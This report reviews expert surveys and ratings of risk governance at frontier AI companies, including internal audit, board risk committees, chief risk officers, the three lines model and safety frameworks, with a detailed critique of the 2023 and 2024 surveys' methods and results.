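# Surveys and ratings of risk governance at frontier AI companies

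## Which governance practices are measured, and what counts as evidence

Risk governance is the set of roles, committees, reporting lines and checks that a company uses to decide which risks to take and to oversee those decisions. In a bank, these determine who can approve a large loan, who can object, and who later checks that the approval followed the rules. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their decisions are about whether to train a larger model, release one to the public or let staff use it early. Some of the possible harms could affect people outside the company, because a model might help someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems.

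Researchers have studied risk governance at these companies mainly by surveying experts about which practices the companies should have and by rating the companies on what they promise or disclose. Both kinds of study borrow their vocabulary from banking and corporate governance, and six practices recur across them.

### The practices

In corporate governance, internal audit is the work of a team that assesses whether risk management works, is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors. Schuett (2023) uses the term in this sense in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, although it often means any check that a company carries out on itself. At an AI company, the auditors might examine how staff chose which dangerous capabilities to test for, sit in on discussions of the results, and interview engineers to find out whether the company follows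 its own safety rules. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest also auditing release gates, escalation routes and the power to override a safety decision. They expect findings about governance to stay valid for longer than findings about a model's behaviour, because ways of defeating a model's safeguards change much faster than a company's committees.

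A board risk committee is a permanent committee of the board of directors that oversees risk management. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its board's Safety and Security Committee. Under OpenAI's published policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the committee can review decisions and require reports from executives, and the board can reverse executives' decisions.

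Below the board, a chief risk officer (called an "executive risk officer" in some ratings) is the senior executive responsible for risk management. For banks, the Bank for International Settlements' *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* calls for this officer to have enough stature, independence and resources, as well as access to the board. The board or its risk committee should also approve any dismissal, so that a chief executive cannot quietly remove an officer who objects. The closest match at an AI company is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who under the company's 2025 policy approves relevant training and deployment decisions and oversees how staff carry out the policy.

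A central risk function is a team that coordinates risk management across the whole company. Without one, biosecurity specialists, security engineers and lawyers may each keep their own list of risks, with nobody responsible for finding the risks missing from all of them. Schuett looked for such teams in public documents and found teams with narrower roles. OpenAI's Preparedness team handled only catastrophic risks, while Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council dealt mostly with the company's ethics principles.

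Enterprise risk management (ERM) is a system for managing all of a company's risks together, with a team as the central risk function. A company can build it on a general standard such as ISO 31000. Ordinary ERM deals largely with threats to the business. The version that *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) put to experts would focus mainly on the company's impact on society.

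In a third-party governance audit, outsiders examine who makes decisions at a company, who receives which reports, and whether committees have the powers they need. In a third-party model audit, they test the model, and in a compliance review, they check whether the company follows its own safety policy. A company with a weak policy could pass a compliance review, so *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) separates compliance from adequacy, which is whether the policy would contain the risk. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had both committed to compliance reviews by the time that paper appeared.

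### Who acts, who challenges and who audits

The three lines model organizes these practices by dividing risk work among the people who take and manage risk, the people who advise and challenge them, and internal audit.

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to release it next month. The research lead and the product managers form the first line. They own the risk, so they test for dangerous capabilities, build the safeguards and recommend release. The chief risk officer's team and the compliance lawyers form the second line, which advises the first line and challenges its work. They might point out that testers had two hours with the model when a real attacker would have months, and ask for another round of tests. The executives then decide.

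Internal audit, the third line, has no vote on the release. Its auditors check whether the company ran the tests its policy requires, whether the risk team's objection reached the executives, and whether anyone overrode the objection and why. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

The chief risk officer therefore tells the board how large the risk from the release is, and the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, tells the board how much it can trust that assessment. Schuett argues that directors need the audit executive's report because most of them work part-time and otherwise depend on what the executives choose to tell them.

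Under *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (Institute of Internal Auditors, 2020), an in-house safety team cannot do the auditors' job, however sceptical it is. People who support and challenge management's decisions are part of management's work and never fully independent of it, whatever their reporting lines. Auditors protect their independence by taking no management decisions and by declining to vouch for work they were recently responsible for, so a safety team that designs safeguards cannot also certify them. The lines are roles and need not match departments, so one person can hold both a first-line role, making decisions, and a second-line role, challenging them. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which of these roles Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer holds.

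### Where the proposals came from

Banks had these structures long before anyone proposed them for AI companies. The model probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators blamed part of the damage on poor risk management and began to recommend the model. The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, still recommends it. In the committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), business lines are responsible for the risks they incur, risk management and compliance functions monitor those risks, and internal audit gives the board assurance that the arrangement works. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals across 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model reported that their organisation followed it.

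Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, described what the model would look like at an AI company. Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet already had internal audit teams, but those teams often neglected AI's effects on society, so the companies had to "bring AI to internal audit". Research labs usually had no such team and had to "bring internal audit to AI". Schuett generally advises against giving second-line duties to existing safety, ethics or policy teams, whose members rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management.

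Schuett's 2023 paper narrows the case to internal audit and bases it largely on incentives. The people who build a model often also evaluate it, and they have reasons to want it released. Companies have promised to pause if their safeguards prove inadequate, but a pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a motive to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors with no stake in the release could catch a company that complies only on paper. They could also correct the board's mistaken beliefs. Schuett cites OpenAI's board, which dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 after directors reportedly came to feel that he had withheld important information, but adds that it is hard to say whether internal audit would have changed anything. Schuett also acknowledges that audits slow things down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that much depends on how good the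 individual auditors are.

On Schuett's view, a company needs both internal and external auditors. External auditors could do the same work with more independence, but Schuett argues that they may lack context, that companies may refuse to show them sensitive research, and that an external audit usually captures a single moment.

In 2022 Schuett found no high-quality study showing that the three lines model reduces risk anywhere. The evidence for internal audit on its own is somewhat better but still modest. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Critics of the model in banking have argued that second-line staff sit too close to the profit-makers and often lack the skill to challenge them, and that several layers of control can leave everyone assuming that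 someone else is in charge. The model also failed to prevent past scandals, although poor implementation might explain that. Schuett acknowledges arguing from plausibility. So when experts endorse one of these practices, or a rater rewards it, they are measuring a company against established custom in other industries, and nobody has shown how much harm that custom prevents.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

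Several ratings depend on a single type of document, the safety framework, which is a company's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks contain conditional promises. For example, OpenAI defines a "High" level of biological and chemical capability, at which a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and promises not to deploy a model at that level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. Such promises require governance because somebody has to judge whether the model has reached the level and whether the reduction is sufficient.

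The first company safety framework focused on severe risks appeared in September 2023. Most of the others followed from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations had voluntarily agreed to publish such a framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

In AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), only one of the eight paragraphs deals directly with governance. In it, signatories agree to develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. The pledge doesn't mention a board committee, a risk officer or an internal auditor. In another paragraph, they agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking their adherence.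 A company could therefore meet all the commitments without having any of the six practices.

Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found accountability provisions in all twelve, though the category is broad enough to include any stated intention to set up internal or external oversight. Campos and colleagues (2025) had already observed in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that the companies' policies generally did not build on or even refer to the risk management literature. Laws in California and the European Union now give the frameworks some legal weight, so their exact wording matters more than it did in 2024.

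### Endorsement, commitment and practice

Each of the six practices raises three questions, which can have different answers: whether experts think companies should have it, whether a given company has promised it in writing, and whether the company does it. Internal audit at Microsoft is an example. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts about an audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Microsoft writes in its framework that the document falls under its corporate governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". Stelling and colleagues could not establish whether this means that auditors review AI risks and controls, or only that they check whether staff followed procedure. The framework also cannot show what the auditors have actually examined.

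Expert surveys measure endorsement. The main one is the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, which asked 51 respondents about 50 practices, and its wording shows why experts can endorse more than a company will commit to. On governance audits, respondents saw one sentence saying that AI labs should commission third-party audits of their governance structures, with no auditor, scope or date specified. The researchers suspect that such abstract wording raised agreement, and that some respondents may have pictured action now and others action years away. A company drafting a commitment has to settle those details and then bear the burden of complying. Participants in a workshop held alongside the survey mentioned two further obstacles: companies may be unwilling to act unless their rivals do too, and a record of known risks could become evidence in a lawsuit.

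Ratings of safety frameworks measure what companies commit to in writing. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, score only the frameworks, not research papers, internal practice or model cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's tests and limits. They acknowledge that companies may do less or more than their frameworks say. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card despite committing to share evaluation results. Google DeepMind's framework identifies no auditing body, but its parent company, Alphabet, has an internal audit function, so someone reading only the framework would miss whatever Alphabet's auditors do. A company that promises outside audits also earns credit for the promise even if it later hires auditors with too little expertise or independence.

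Evidence of practice is the scarcest kind. The AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts convened by the Future of Life Institute grades companies, considers frameworks along with other evidence, such as model cards and safety research. Other scorecards compare particular pledges with the public record. These instruments come closer to measuring conduct, but companies seldom disclose the facts that would matter most for governance, such as whether a risk committee has ever stopped a release. Outside checks mainly cover model capabilities, safeguards and information security. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that they extend to company-wide governance or to compliance with safety frameworks.

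Stelling and colleagues argue that without independent audits, outsiders cannot judge how careful a company is from how thorough its document is. Governance audits and compliance reviews would supply much of the missing evidence. A company that lacks them loses a few points in a rating, and nobody outside it can check the rest of its score.

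## The 2023 expert survey of 50 safety and governance practices

When Schuett and colleagues sent out their survey in April 2023, no frontier developer had published a safety framework, and there was no agreed list of what such a company should do. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, described a process in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators could then write the standards into law. They wanted to help best practices emerge by finding out which practices experts already supported.

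The survey called frontier developers "AGI labs". It defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. An AGI lab was any organisation with the stated goal of building AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The survey also counted Microsoft and Meta, which were doing similar research.

### Who answered

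The researchers invited 92 people. They first picked sectors (labs, academia, civil society and others, including government and consulting), then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation. They also added some individuals from outside those organisations. They judged expertise mainly from people's publications and jobs, and also considered who seemed available and willing. This is a purposive sample, chosen by judgement instead of at random. The results describe the people who answered, and applying them to other experts requires trusting the researchers' selection.

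Of the 92 people invited, 51 answered. This response rate of 55.4% is high for a survey of AI researchers, but the views of the other 41 are unknown. On internal audit, for example, 44 of the 51 agreed. Support among all 92 would have been 48% if the other 41 had all disagreed and 92% if they had all agreed, though neither extreme is likely. The researchers acknowledge that the people who answered may differ from those who didn't.

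Twenty-five respondents (49%) worked at labs. The paper's table of sectors gives 43.9% because it uses the total of 57 selections, and some respondents ticked more than one sector. Academia and civil society each had 13. One person ticked "consulting firm" and nobody ticked "government".

Thirty-three respondents allowed the researchers to publish their names. Eleven were at Google DeepMind and one, Jason Clinton, was at Anthropic. None gave OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta as an affiliation, though some of the 18 unnamed respondents may have worked at those companies. The DeepMind respondents included Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna, who had written about the strategy of the company's alignment team, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The lab results may therefore over-represent Google DeepMind, and may also over-represent safety staff rather than the executives who would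 have to appoint a risk officer or accept an auditor.

Respondents from outside the labs included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Toby Ord, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, and Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Robert Trager worked at the same institute as the researchers who ran the survey. Nobody on the list gave a bank or an audit firm as an affiliation, although banks and audit firms have most of the experience with these governance practices.

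### What they were asked

Almost all of the 50 statements took the form "AGI labs should..." The researchers drew them from labs' existing practices, labs' announced plans, proposals in the literature and conversations with colleagues. Respondents had to answer 30 statements and could skip the other 20, each of which 36 to 39 people answered.

Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale, scored from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree", with 0 for "neither agree nor disagree". The researchers excluded "I don't know" answers from the means but included them in the percentages, which substantially affects some of the governance results. They did not ask respondents to explain their answers. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement if they answered all 50 and 22 seconds if they answered only the required ones.

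The survey was open from 26 April to 8 May 2023. On 5 May the researchers held a one-hour online workshop for the same invitees on how labs could create and carry out such practices, and the obstacles to doing so. They reminded the 21 attendees to fill in the survey, so some respondents may have answered after discussing the subject with the researchers. The published results do not separate answers given before the workshop from those given after it.

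Schuett and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan and mostly followed it. They dropped a planned regression on sector and gender because the sample was too small. They published the code and the responses, but withheld the demographic data and written comments to keep responses anonymous.

### Near-universal agreement

A majority of respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. The exception was the statement that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model, which 42.1% agreed with. For the average statement, 85.2% of respondents agreed at least somewhat and 4.6% disagreed. The mean score across all 50 statements was 1.39, a little under halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree".

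Fifty of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed with each of seven statements. These included assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, commissioning third-party audits of models, restricting how people can use a deployed model, and hiring external red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. Assessing risks before deployment had the highest mean score, 1.90, and 47 respondents strongly agreed with it.

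The researchers used a clustering method to look for groups of respondents with similar patterns of answers, but the four groups it produced overlapped too much to be meaningful. Men's and women's answers did not differ significantly either.

The respondents agreed so widely that the survey is better at identifying the practices experts support slightly less than the ones they support most. More than half of the respondents strongly agreed with 28 of the 50 statements. They didn't have to rank the statements or choose between them, so an expert who thought a practice slightly useful and one who thought it indispensable could both answer "strongly agree".

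### Results for the governance practices

The survey included five of the six risk governance practices. It had no statement about the sixth, a central risk function, and the closest statement was about enterprise risk management (ERM).

| Practice | What labs should have | Answered | Agreed | "I don't know" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | A permanent committee of the board that oversees risk management | 37 | 81.1% | 10.8% | 1.39 |
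| Chief risk officer | A senior executive responsible for risk management | 38 | 78.9% | 10.5% | 1.38 |
| Third-party governance audits | Audits of the lab's governance structures by outsiders | 37 | 86.5% | 5.4% | 1.34 |
| Internal audit | A team that assesses how well risk management works, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board | 51 | 86.3% | 0% | 1.29 |
| ERM | A framework such as ISO 31000, adapted to AGI and focused mainly on the lab's impact on society | 51 | 56.9% | 25.5% | 1.00 |

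These practices ranked 26th, 27th, 31st, 36th and 44th out of 50 by mean score. Two related statements scored about as high as the best of them: that at least two people should make critical decisions about developing and deploying models (1.43), and that labs should publish how they make high-stakes decisions (1.38).

The board committee shows how the two measures work. Of the 37 people who answered, 20 strongly agreed, 10 somewhat agreed, one was neutral, nobody somewhat disagreed, two strongly disagreed and four did not know. The scores add up as follows:

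(20 × 2) + (10 × 1) + (1 × 0) + (2 × −2) = 40 + 10 + 0 − 4 = 46

The mean of 1.39 is the total score of 46 divided by the 33 people who gave an opinion. The agreement figure of 81.1% is the 30 people who agreed divided by all 37 respondents, including the four who answered "I don't know", so those four answers lower the percentage but do not affect the mean.

Excluding the "don't know" answers makes a large difference for ERM. Twenty-nine people agreed, three disagreed, six were neutral and 13 did not know. Agreement was 56.9% among all 51 respondents and 76.3% among the 38 who had an opinion. A reader who sees only the first figure might conclude that nearly half of the experts had doubts about ERM, when a quarter of them had no view.

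Leaving out the "I don't know" answers also changes the order of the other four. Agreement rises to 91.4% for governance audits, 90.9% for the board committee and 88.2% for the chief risk officer. Internal audit stays at 86.3%, because all 51 people had a view on it, so it falls from almost level with the best-supported governance practice to second from last.

These gaps are too small to interpret. The standard error of a mean is roughly how much it would vary if one repeated the survey with similar people, and the usual margin of uncertainty is about two standard errors either side. That gives a range of about 1.0 to 1.7 for the board committee (standard error 0.18) and about 1.0 to 1.5 for internal audit (standard error 0.13). The two statements also had different sets of respondents, since everyone had to answer the one on internal audit but 14 people skipped the one on the board committee.

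The evidence is much stronger that experts favored auditing a company's models over auditing the company itself. All 51 respondents answered the statements on internal audit and on third-party model audits. Forty-three strongly agreed with model audits (mean 1.80) and 26 with internal audit (mean 1.29). Experts wanted both, but they clearly preferred having outsiders test the model to having auditors check how the company manages risk. Third-party governance audits also scored well below model audits, with a mean of 1.34. Schuett and colleagues suggest that this may be because governance audits are less well known.

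### Why so many people had no view on ERM

Enterprise risk management (ERM) had the highest rate of "I don't know" answers in the survey. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents knew neither the concept nor the two frameworks given as examples, ISO 31000 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. They wrote that they should have described ERM more accessibly.

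A similarly worded statement, that labs should comply with information security standards, gives some support to this explanation. It also named two examples, and it had the fifth-highest rate of "I don't know" answers (13.7%). But among people who had a view, agreement was stronger for security standards (a mean of 1.48) than for ERM (1.00). Unfamiliarity explains why 13 people declined to answer and probably some of the six neutral answers, but it doesn't fully explain why only 14 people strongly agreed.

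The result also reflects who was surveyed. Risk managers routinely work with standards such as ISO 31000, but a quarter of the respondents, who were chosen for their expertise in AI safety and governance, could not say whether labs should adopt one. A panel with more risk managers would have had a view on questions such as whether ERM would help a frontier developer, though that view might have been more favorable or more critical.

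At the end of the survey, the researchers asked which practices were missing. One respondent, who knew the risk management literature, suggested that labs use the three lines model, which none of the survey's statements had mentioned. Schuett, the survey's lead author, had been arguing for that model since 2022. The suggestion shows that at least one invited expert also favored it, but the survey didn't measure how many others would have supported it.

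Respondents suggested 50 additional practices, several of which concerned who holds power inside a company. One person wanted an independent board with technical expertise in AI safety and a mandate to put society's benefit above profit. Another wanted controls to stop any single person or group from deploying a system that the company's governance process had found potentially harmful. Only two ideas came from more than one person. Two people suggested an internal review board, and two suggested a "merge-and-assist" clause, which is a promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI safely and help it instead.

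### Lab staff compared with everyone else

In the paper, mean agreement across all 50 statements was 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. This suggested that the people who would have to follow the new rules favoured them most. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues concluded in *New Survey* (2023), a summary for general readers, that the experts closest to the technology agreed most.

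The paper's own tables do not support this. The means of the 50 statements average 1.42 for lab staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, so the average for academics is slightly higher than for lab staff.

The statistical test also has problems. The researchers used a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every rating from one group with every rating from the other and counts how often the first group's rating is higher. They applied it to individual ratings, so the 25 lab employees entered the test as more than a thousand observations. Those observations are not independent, because a person who tends to tick "strongly agree" does so on many statements, and the test therefore makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. The paper also reports a count of 1,106,715 for labs against civil society, but 25 people in one group and 13 in the other, each rating 50 statements, can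 produce at most 812,500 pairs. The claim that labs were more supportive of the practices than everyone else is best set aside until someone reconciles these figures.

On the individual statements, lab staff gave the board committee and the chief risk officer higher scores than academics and civil society did, and gave internal audit and enterprise risk management (ERM) lower scores. The next table gives the mean scores, with the number of respondents who had an opinion in brackets. It omits four respondents who were from other sectors or did not state a sector.

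Respondents disagreed so rarely that we can work out which group the disagreement came from using the published counts, means and standard errors. The last two columns show who disagreed and what the means would be without their responses.

| Practice | Lab staff | Others | Who disagreed | Means without them (labs, others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | 1.61 (18) | 1.08 (12) | 2 others | 1.61, 1.70 |
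| Chief risk officer | 1.53 (19) | 1.25 (12) | 1 other | 1.53, 1.55 |
| Third-party governance audits | 1.30 (20) | 1.42 (12) | 1 at a lab | 1.47, 1.42 |
| Internal audit | 1.12 (25) | 1.55 (22) | 3 at labs | 1.45, 1.55 |
| ERM | 0.71 (17) | 1.24 (17) | 3 at labs | 1.21, 1.24 |

Each gap between lab staff and outsiders in the first two columns depends on one to three people. On the board committee, one academic and one person from civil society strongly disagreed. Without them, the other outsiders were slightly more enthusiastic than lab staff. On internal audit, all three opponents worked at labs, and without them the gap shrinks from 0.43 to about 0.1. The gaps are therefore weak evidence that lab staff prefer a board committee and a risk officer because managers can accept them, and like internal audit less because its reports bypass managers.

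The views of respondents who disagreed count as much as anyone's, so a measure of opinion should include them. All the opposition to internal audit came from inside the companies, which may matter, but three lab employees out of 25 are a weak basis for a claim about what labs think. The researchers did not ask why people disagreed, and the published tables do not show whether the same person objected to several practices.

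In formal tests, Schuett and colleagues found no significant difference between sectors on any single statement. Because a few of 50 tests will look significant by luck, they used a correction that would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.001 instead of the usual 0.05. Even the largest gap in the survey, on letting researchers from other labs examine a model before deployment, did not meet that threshold. Lab staff gave this practice 1.22, and the others gave it 0.25.

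The groups may have disagreed even where the survey found no significant difference. For internal audit, the uncertainty range runs from lab staff's average support being about 0.95 points lower than the others' to 0.1 points higher, so there may be a real difference or none. Researchers would need roughly 70 people in each group, or about 140 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.43 points in a single test at the usual 0.05 significance level. Schuett and colleagues invited only 92 people, and they warn that significance tests on samples of this size "can be capricious".

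Eight of the 25 lab employees answered "I don't know" about ERM, as did five of the 22 other respondents, which is also not a clear difference.

### Agreement without costs or dates

In 2025 the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had two evaluators assess the survey. According to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025), both rated it highly and considered it valuable for policy. Pacchiardi and Reinstein managed the process and disclosed a minor conflict of interest in one of the evaluations. The evaluators' main complaint was that respondents could agree with a practice without considering its drawbacks. In a published extract, one evaluator asked whether people would still support red teaming or third-party audits that significantly delayed product releases.

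Many of the most popular statements in the survey include a word that makes them hard to oppose. For example, 98% of respondents agreed that labs should establish "appropriate" safety restrictions, and 97% agreed that they should take "adequate" measures against espionage. Support was much lower for some statements that would clearly burden companies. Only 56.8% agreed that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones, which would mean asking a company to hold back its best product. Some respondents may also have doubted that this would make anyone safer.

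The governance statements were better than most in this respect. Having a board risk committee is a yes-or-no matter, and the statement on internal audit specified both the auditors' independence and their reporting line. But the statements left out most of what determines whether these bodies matter. A board committee that met twice a year and could only ask questions would satisfy the definition as well as one that could stop a release. The statements also didn't specify how many staff a chief risk officer should have or whether an executive would need the board's consent to fire the officer, so two respondents who strongly agreed could have had quite different companies in mind.

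Respondents could also have had different years in mind, since none of the governance statements gave a date. A company can accept internal audit in principle and still postpone it indefinitely.

Schuett and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism and called the high level of agreement "a feature, not a bug". They argued that a survey can establish which general ideas have broad support, and that others can then do the slower work of making those ideas concrete. This is a fair defence of the survey as a first step. Specifying powers, budgets and deadlines for 50 practices would have made the survey very long, and respondents might have objected to details of ideas they supported.

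The defence is weaker for some of the uses that the paper recommends, such as helping US regulators and legislators prioritise policies. Respondents never had to choose one measure over another, so the results would help a regulator more in listing measures to examine than in deciding which to impose first.

### How the sample and the statements were chosen

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) also raises the concern that safety-minded people were over-represented. Schuett and colleagues largely concede this. They looked for people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and think their list was probably biased towards experts they knew. They suggest future surveys include safety engineers, scholars of organisations, and people from other safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

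This bias probably raised agreement with most statements, because people who have made a career of AI risk are likely to favour measures against it. Its effect on agreement with the governance practices is harder to predict. Few respondents had worked with internal auditors or sat on a risk committee. People with that experience might be more enthusiastic about these practices than the respondents were, or more sceptical, like critics of the three lines model in banking. The survey was unlikely to pick up such objections.

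The other Unjournal evaluator suggested that the survey might be partly circular, because some of the statements came from practices that labs already had or had announced, and almost half of the respondents worked at labs. Lab staff may therefore have been partly approving what their employers were doing. This is a reasonable worry about red teaming, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all used at the time. It applies less to internal audit, board risk committees and chief risk officers, because lab staff on average endorsed all three even though none of the labs appeared to have them.

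Schuett and colleagues write that their findings suggest labs need to improve their risk management, and their risk governance in particular. An Unjournal evaluator was willing to agree with the claim but could not see how it followed from the results. The objection is correct, because the survey measured what 51 people thought labs should do, and a conclusion about what labs need to improve also requires evidence of what labs were doing. Schuett and colleagues had some of that evidence from public documents, but not from the survey responses.

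The survey did not ask experts to explain their ratings, which is its most basic gap. An expert who somewhat agreed that companies should have internal audit might have thought it mildly useful, or very useful but hard to staff, or useful only after a company has a risk function worth auditing. Each view would call for a different response from a company. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, including Dreksler from the 2023 survey, did ask for explanations.

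## Later expert surveys on which measures reduce risk

In August 2024, Uuk and colleagues asked whether a measure would effectively reduce a particular risk if companies adopted it, whereas Schuett and colleagues had asked in 2023 whether AGI labs should adopt each practice.

An expert can answer these two questions differently. One may think that companies should tell the public how they decide to release a model, but doubt that doing so would prevent a cyberattack. Another may be certain that a ban on new models would reduce the risk, but still oppose it because of its drawbacks. Uuk and colleagues warn that experts who agree that a measure works do not necessarily want companies to adopt it.

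The answers also do not show how much risk a measure would remove. Respondents answered on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so an expert could strongly agree that a measure was effective while expecting it to remove only a tenth of the risk.

Respondents also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. This makes the measures easier to compare, but it suits internal audit poorly. Schuett had doubts about auditors' skill and independence, and the assumption removes those doubts, which favours internal audit. But auditors are there to find rules that staff carry out poorly, and they would find little if the company carried out every other measure well. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

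### How the researchers chose the measures

The researchers, led by Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, drew up a list of 37 measures from academic papers, company policies and government documents. They took it to a June 2024 conference held by UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Fifteen attendees rated the measures before discussing them in a workshop.

The attendees rated intolerable risk thresholds highest. These are limits set by a third party that would force a company to halt development or deployment. The next-highest ratings went to spending more on safety relative to capabilities, pre-deployment risk assessments, third-party model audits and whistleblower protections. No measure was rated extremely effective by a majority of the attendees.

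This early list had separate entries for internal audit, chief risk officers, board risk committees, ethics reviews and dual control, a rule that at least two people must make critical decisions. Ethics reviews and dual control were among the five lowest-rated measures. One attendee wrote of ethics reviews that "recent events at OpenAI indicate how ineffective these can be". Another pointed out that dual control can fail if nobody has properly vetted the two people. Internal audit, risk officers and board committees were in neither the top five nor the bottom five.

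When the researchers then cut the list to 27 measures, they merged all five of these entries into one, "risk-focused governance structures". Its description covered board risk committees, chief risk officers, multi-party authorisation, ethics boards, and internal audit teams that report directly to the board.

### Who answered

Uuk and colleagues approached 303 experts, again chosen by judgement instead of at random. Of these, 76 completed the survey and another 29 started but did not finish it. The response rate of 25% was less than half that of the 2023 survey, which the researchers attributed partly to the August holidays and the survey's length.

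Only six of this survey's 76 respondents worked in industry, whereas almost half of the 2023 respondents worked at labs. The researchers approached about 52 people from industry, and roughly one in nine responded, compared with more than a quarter of the academics and non-profit staff. The results are therefore weak evidence of what companies think of these measures.

The sample also covered a wider range of expertise. Only 29 respondents specialised in AI safety, and the others were experts in critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and bias, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The survey covered four matching types of harm, all of which the EU's AI Act treats as systemic risks, meaning risks from the most capable models that could affect society as a whole. Respondents rated the measures against all four types, including those outside their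 own field.

### What the experts rated highest

The next table gives the percentage of the 76 experts who strongly or somewhat agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each risk. It includes every measure related to governance. For comparison, it also includes unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model), which ranked last overall. The last column shows how many experts included the measure among the ten they thought would work best in combination, and its rank out of 27.

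| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias | In the best ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits before deployment | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% | 64% (1st) |
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% | 55% (2nd) |
| Whistleblower protections | 72% | 66% | 75% | 70% | 54% (3rd) |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 82% | 70% | 86% | 78% | 53% (4th) |
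| Risk-focused governance structures | 74% | 59% | 79% | 63% | 49% (5th) |
| External assessment of testing | 79% | 63% | 83% | 74% | 45% (joint 7th) |
| Risk assessments before development | 61% | 55% | 66% | 53% | 34% (16th) |
| Transparent governance structures | 67% | 61% | 67% | 61% | 32% (joint 19th) |
| Unlearning | 37% | 16% | 50% | 26% | 9% (27th) |

Incident reporting had the most support for three of the four risks. For bias, the leading measure was giving vetted outside researchers deeper access to models (80%). The lowest-ranked measures were mainly technical ones, such as training models to be harmless, along with registering large training runs with a government in advance.

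Governance structures ranked sixth for critical sectors, joint seventh for CBRN risks, tenth for democratic processes and eleventh for bias. They ranked fifth when experts had to choose only ten measures, which is useful evidence because the 2023 respondents never had to choose between practices. About half of the experts included governance structures in their ten, and AI safety specialists were only slightly more likely to do so (15 of 29) than the other experts (22 of 47).

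The exact rank matters less, because even if the 76 experts were a random sample, a result of 49% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That range includes the results for every measure ranked second to fourteenth.

Experts also agreed less strongly about governance structures than about some other measures in the table. On CBRN risks, 60 experts agreed at least somewhat that governance structures would be effective, 28 of them strongly. For whistleblower protections, 57 agreed at least somewhat, 39 of them strongly.

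Uuk and colleagues single out third-party model audits, incident reporting and pre-deployment risk assessments. They report that these measures passed two thresholds: more than 60% of the experts agreed that they would help with each of the four risks, and they appeared in more than 40% of the experts' combinations of measures. Whistleblower protections, external assessment of testing, and spending on safety relative to capabilities also passed both. Governance structures missed the first threshold by one expert, because 45 of the 76 agreed that they would help protect democratic processes and 46 were needed. The researchers still include them among their eight priority measures for companies.

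### Doubts about self-regulation

The researchers read about 120 pages of comments, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help find patterns. They concluded that experts thought less of measures that depend only on a company's internal processes, including governance structures, unless they were combined with independent oversight. Several experts worried that companies assessing their own models would be biased towards releasing them.

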